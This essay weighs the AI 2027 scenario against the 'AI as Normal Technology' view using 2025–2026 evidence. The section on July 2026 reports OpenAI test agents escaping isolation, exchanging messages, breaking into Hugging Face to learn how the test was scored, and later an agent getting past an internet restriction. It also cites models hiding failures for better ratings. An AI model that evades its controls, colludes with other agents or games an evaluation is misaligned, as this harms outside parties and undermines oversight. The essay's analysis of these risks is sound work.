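In early 2026, AI Futures Project concluded that the quantities it had predicted for 2025 were progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. For example, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best system scored 74.5%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

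The group got 65% by averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%. For the length of programming tasks that AI can handle, progress was 104% as fast as the group's model implied but only 66% as fast as its published curve, which contained an error. The group deserves credit for grading itself and disclosing this. But the grade measures how fast events are following the scenario's path, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the path leads to superintelligence at any speed.

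The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019, though a correction in March cut the recent values by up to 20%. By May, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had reached at least 16 hours. METR says it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

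On the group's model, the pace of *AI 2027* implies that by the end of 2026 AI will complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time. METR's current tasks could not confirm or refute that, which is a problem for the next round of grading, because a good prediction needs a measure that will still work when it comes due.

Two predictions that the groups shared are also in doubt. Their joint statement said that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticized Google for withholding the code, the logs and the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines, but they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. The two groups had also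 said that AI would probably not be discovering new science independently by early 2029. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. If mathematics counts as science, and if the model needed little direction, both groups underestimated AI in the same way, and the result wouldn't favor either group's view over the other's.

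The evidence on AI research matters more, because the two groups disagree about where it leads. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need an outside check. In their 2025 conversation, before this increase began, Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies started deferring to AI over broad areas of work, with AI leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's figure shows only part of the change they discussed, because it covers research alone and people still supervise the work.

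If AI were already making AI research much faster, AI systems should be improving faster too. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025 and by 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The best systems thus improved at about the same rate while AI took over much more of the work at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute this to bottlenecks elsewhere, but *AI 2027* also predicts that other steps will hold research back until AI can do nearly all of them. Steady growth in the index could also hide some acceleration if new improvements are getting harder to find.

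AI Futures Project gave itself a low grade on its forecast of how much AI would speed up research. METR had found in a randomized trial that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. In a later reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh, because the speedup from AI had grown a good deal over 2025, though the group had also lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start. When forecasters revise a starting point, they have to choose whether to grade the growth or the level, and it is better to choose in advance.

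### The break-in of July 2026 and the pauses

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

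Neither forecast contained this event, but people on both sides had described parts of it. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches a model to program also makes it a good hacker, and the model sometimes hides its failures to get better ratings. That resembles agents trying to learn how a test will score them. Narayanan said in 2025 that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself. He added that small failures help society build something like an immune system. According to the joint statement, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect.

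Both sides can therefore fairly claim to have expected something of the kind. But the agents did harm outside OpenAI during a test, which counts against the normal-technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Ellen and Frank were watching for this sort of accident, though nobody has shown that it reached their $100 million threshold. The incident also weakens the claim that control is not especially hard, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and took a week to trace the attack to them. However, OpenAI did contain them and could study what went wrong afterward, which is how Narayanan expects people to learn.

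It is now difficult to say how much this should change anyone's view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not tried to quantify probabilities, and a scenario such as *AI 2027* describes one course of events without giving its odds. So any ratio a reader works out today comes from hindsight.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month it reportedly shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

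A reader of *AI 2027* might have expected competition to prevent such pauses, but they are only mild evidence against its picture of a race, because most lasted weeks and the companies chose them. Someone who compares AI with aviation might see the pauses as the ordinary response to an accident, in which an airline grounds and inspects its planes. But regulators can also ground an airline's planes against its wishes, whereas the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

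Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May 2026 that resilience is better than extraordinary intervention, such as broad limits on which models companies may release. They conceded that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warned that those that don't may be forced into harsher, less effective measures. The AI Futures Project wants stronger intervention. According to Rodriguez and Cox, in its 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, which delays superintelligence until 2040. In September the two countries announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which fall far short of such a ban.

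### Why fast capability with slow adoption fits both views

So far, AI's abilities have grown quickly while most organizations have changed slowly. Both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* allow for this combination, although people tend to count the fast growth as evidence for the first and the slow change as evidence for the second. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow effects even if abilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. *AI 2027* describes much the same combination until AI can automate AI research.

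A survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, shows that short-term accuracy does little to distinguish the camps. At the start of 2025, it asked 421 people, most of them worried about AI, to predict the year. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were less accurate on AI's effects in the world. Respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

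Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expected this later. One reason may be that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. People who think a high score shows that AI can nearly do the job will expect faster change than those who think it shows only that AI can pass the test.

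The two sides can judge the same forecast differently. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an essay predicting AI's progress up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor find it remarkably accurate about technology but mostly wrong about society, and say that Kokotajlo conceded as much. These judgments are compatible, but each side emphasizes the part that supports its own view.

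The journalist Derek Thompson combines parts of both worldviews. He accepts that AI looks like a normal technology in the economic figures, but thinks its dangers may call for extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the worldviews risks inconsistency. Thompson's mixture seems consistent, though, because slow adoption can reassure people about jobs without reassuring them about attacks. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out themselves, an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganize their work before using AI to cause harm.

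### Analogies that imply little until late

The comparison with gorillas is hard to check for a different reason. It concerns what happens when one kind of agent becomes much more capable than another, and AI is not yet much more capable than people. It therefore implies almost nothing about weaker systems, and the same is true of the claim that a system will cooperate until it is strong enough to win.

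The gorilla comparison may be right about much more powerful AI even if it doesn't predict how today's chatbots behave. An engineer who says that a dam will break when the water reaches 30 meters makes no prediction about what happens at ten. The engineer may be right, and people living downstream would be foolish to wait and see. But the engineer can't cite a leak at ten meters as confirmation unless the reasoning about 30 meters also predicts leaks at ten. Likewise, people who use the gorilla comparison can't count every misbehaving chatbot as support while dismissing every obedient one as too weak to matter.

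Narayanan makes a similar complaint about predictions of sudden danger. He says that unless people can observe some continuous measure, the case for costly precautions has the same structure as an argument that aliens might land tomorrow. It is fair to ask for such a measure. The engineer could meet that demand by inspecting the concrete, and Cotra met it in their conversation by proposing to watch how much AI companies defer to their own systems.

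The normal-technology view has the same gap, since it doesn't cover what comes after advanced AI, and Narayanan places companies run entirely by AI in that later period. So neither the gorilla comparison nor the electricity comparison gives dated predictions for the period that worries people most.

People can still test some of the underlying assumptions. One is that AI must learn messy work by doing it. Narayanan said it would count as evidence against his view if an agent trained almost entirely in games and simulations then handled real tasks reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He also said it would be a big shift if, by 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it. Both sides could estimate the probability of such results by the end of 2027 and agree on who would run the test.

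Another assumption is that controls will keep working as AI improves. Researchers could check this with the test suggested earlier, which counts how often agents use a forbidden way to finish a task, by keeping the safeguards fixed while the models improve. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the rate should stay low with reasonable safeguards. If *AI 2027* is right, it should rise as the models become able to get around them. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can yet grade claims about alignment the way they grade test scores. This rate would not reveal a model's goals, but both sides could at least make predictions about it that can be graded.

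The most informative observation may come late, if AI systems come to do nearly all the research at a leading company. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that superintelligence would follow about a year after AI systems fully automate programming, and Lifland's is about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to remain tied to the slower process of learning from the world. A year of steady improvement after programming is automated would be strong evidence for their view, while a sudden acceleration would be strong evidence against it but might leave little time to use the result.
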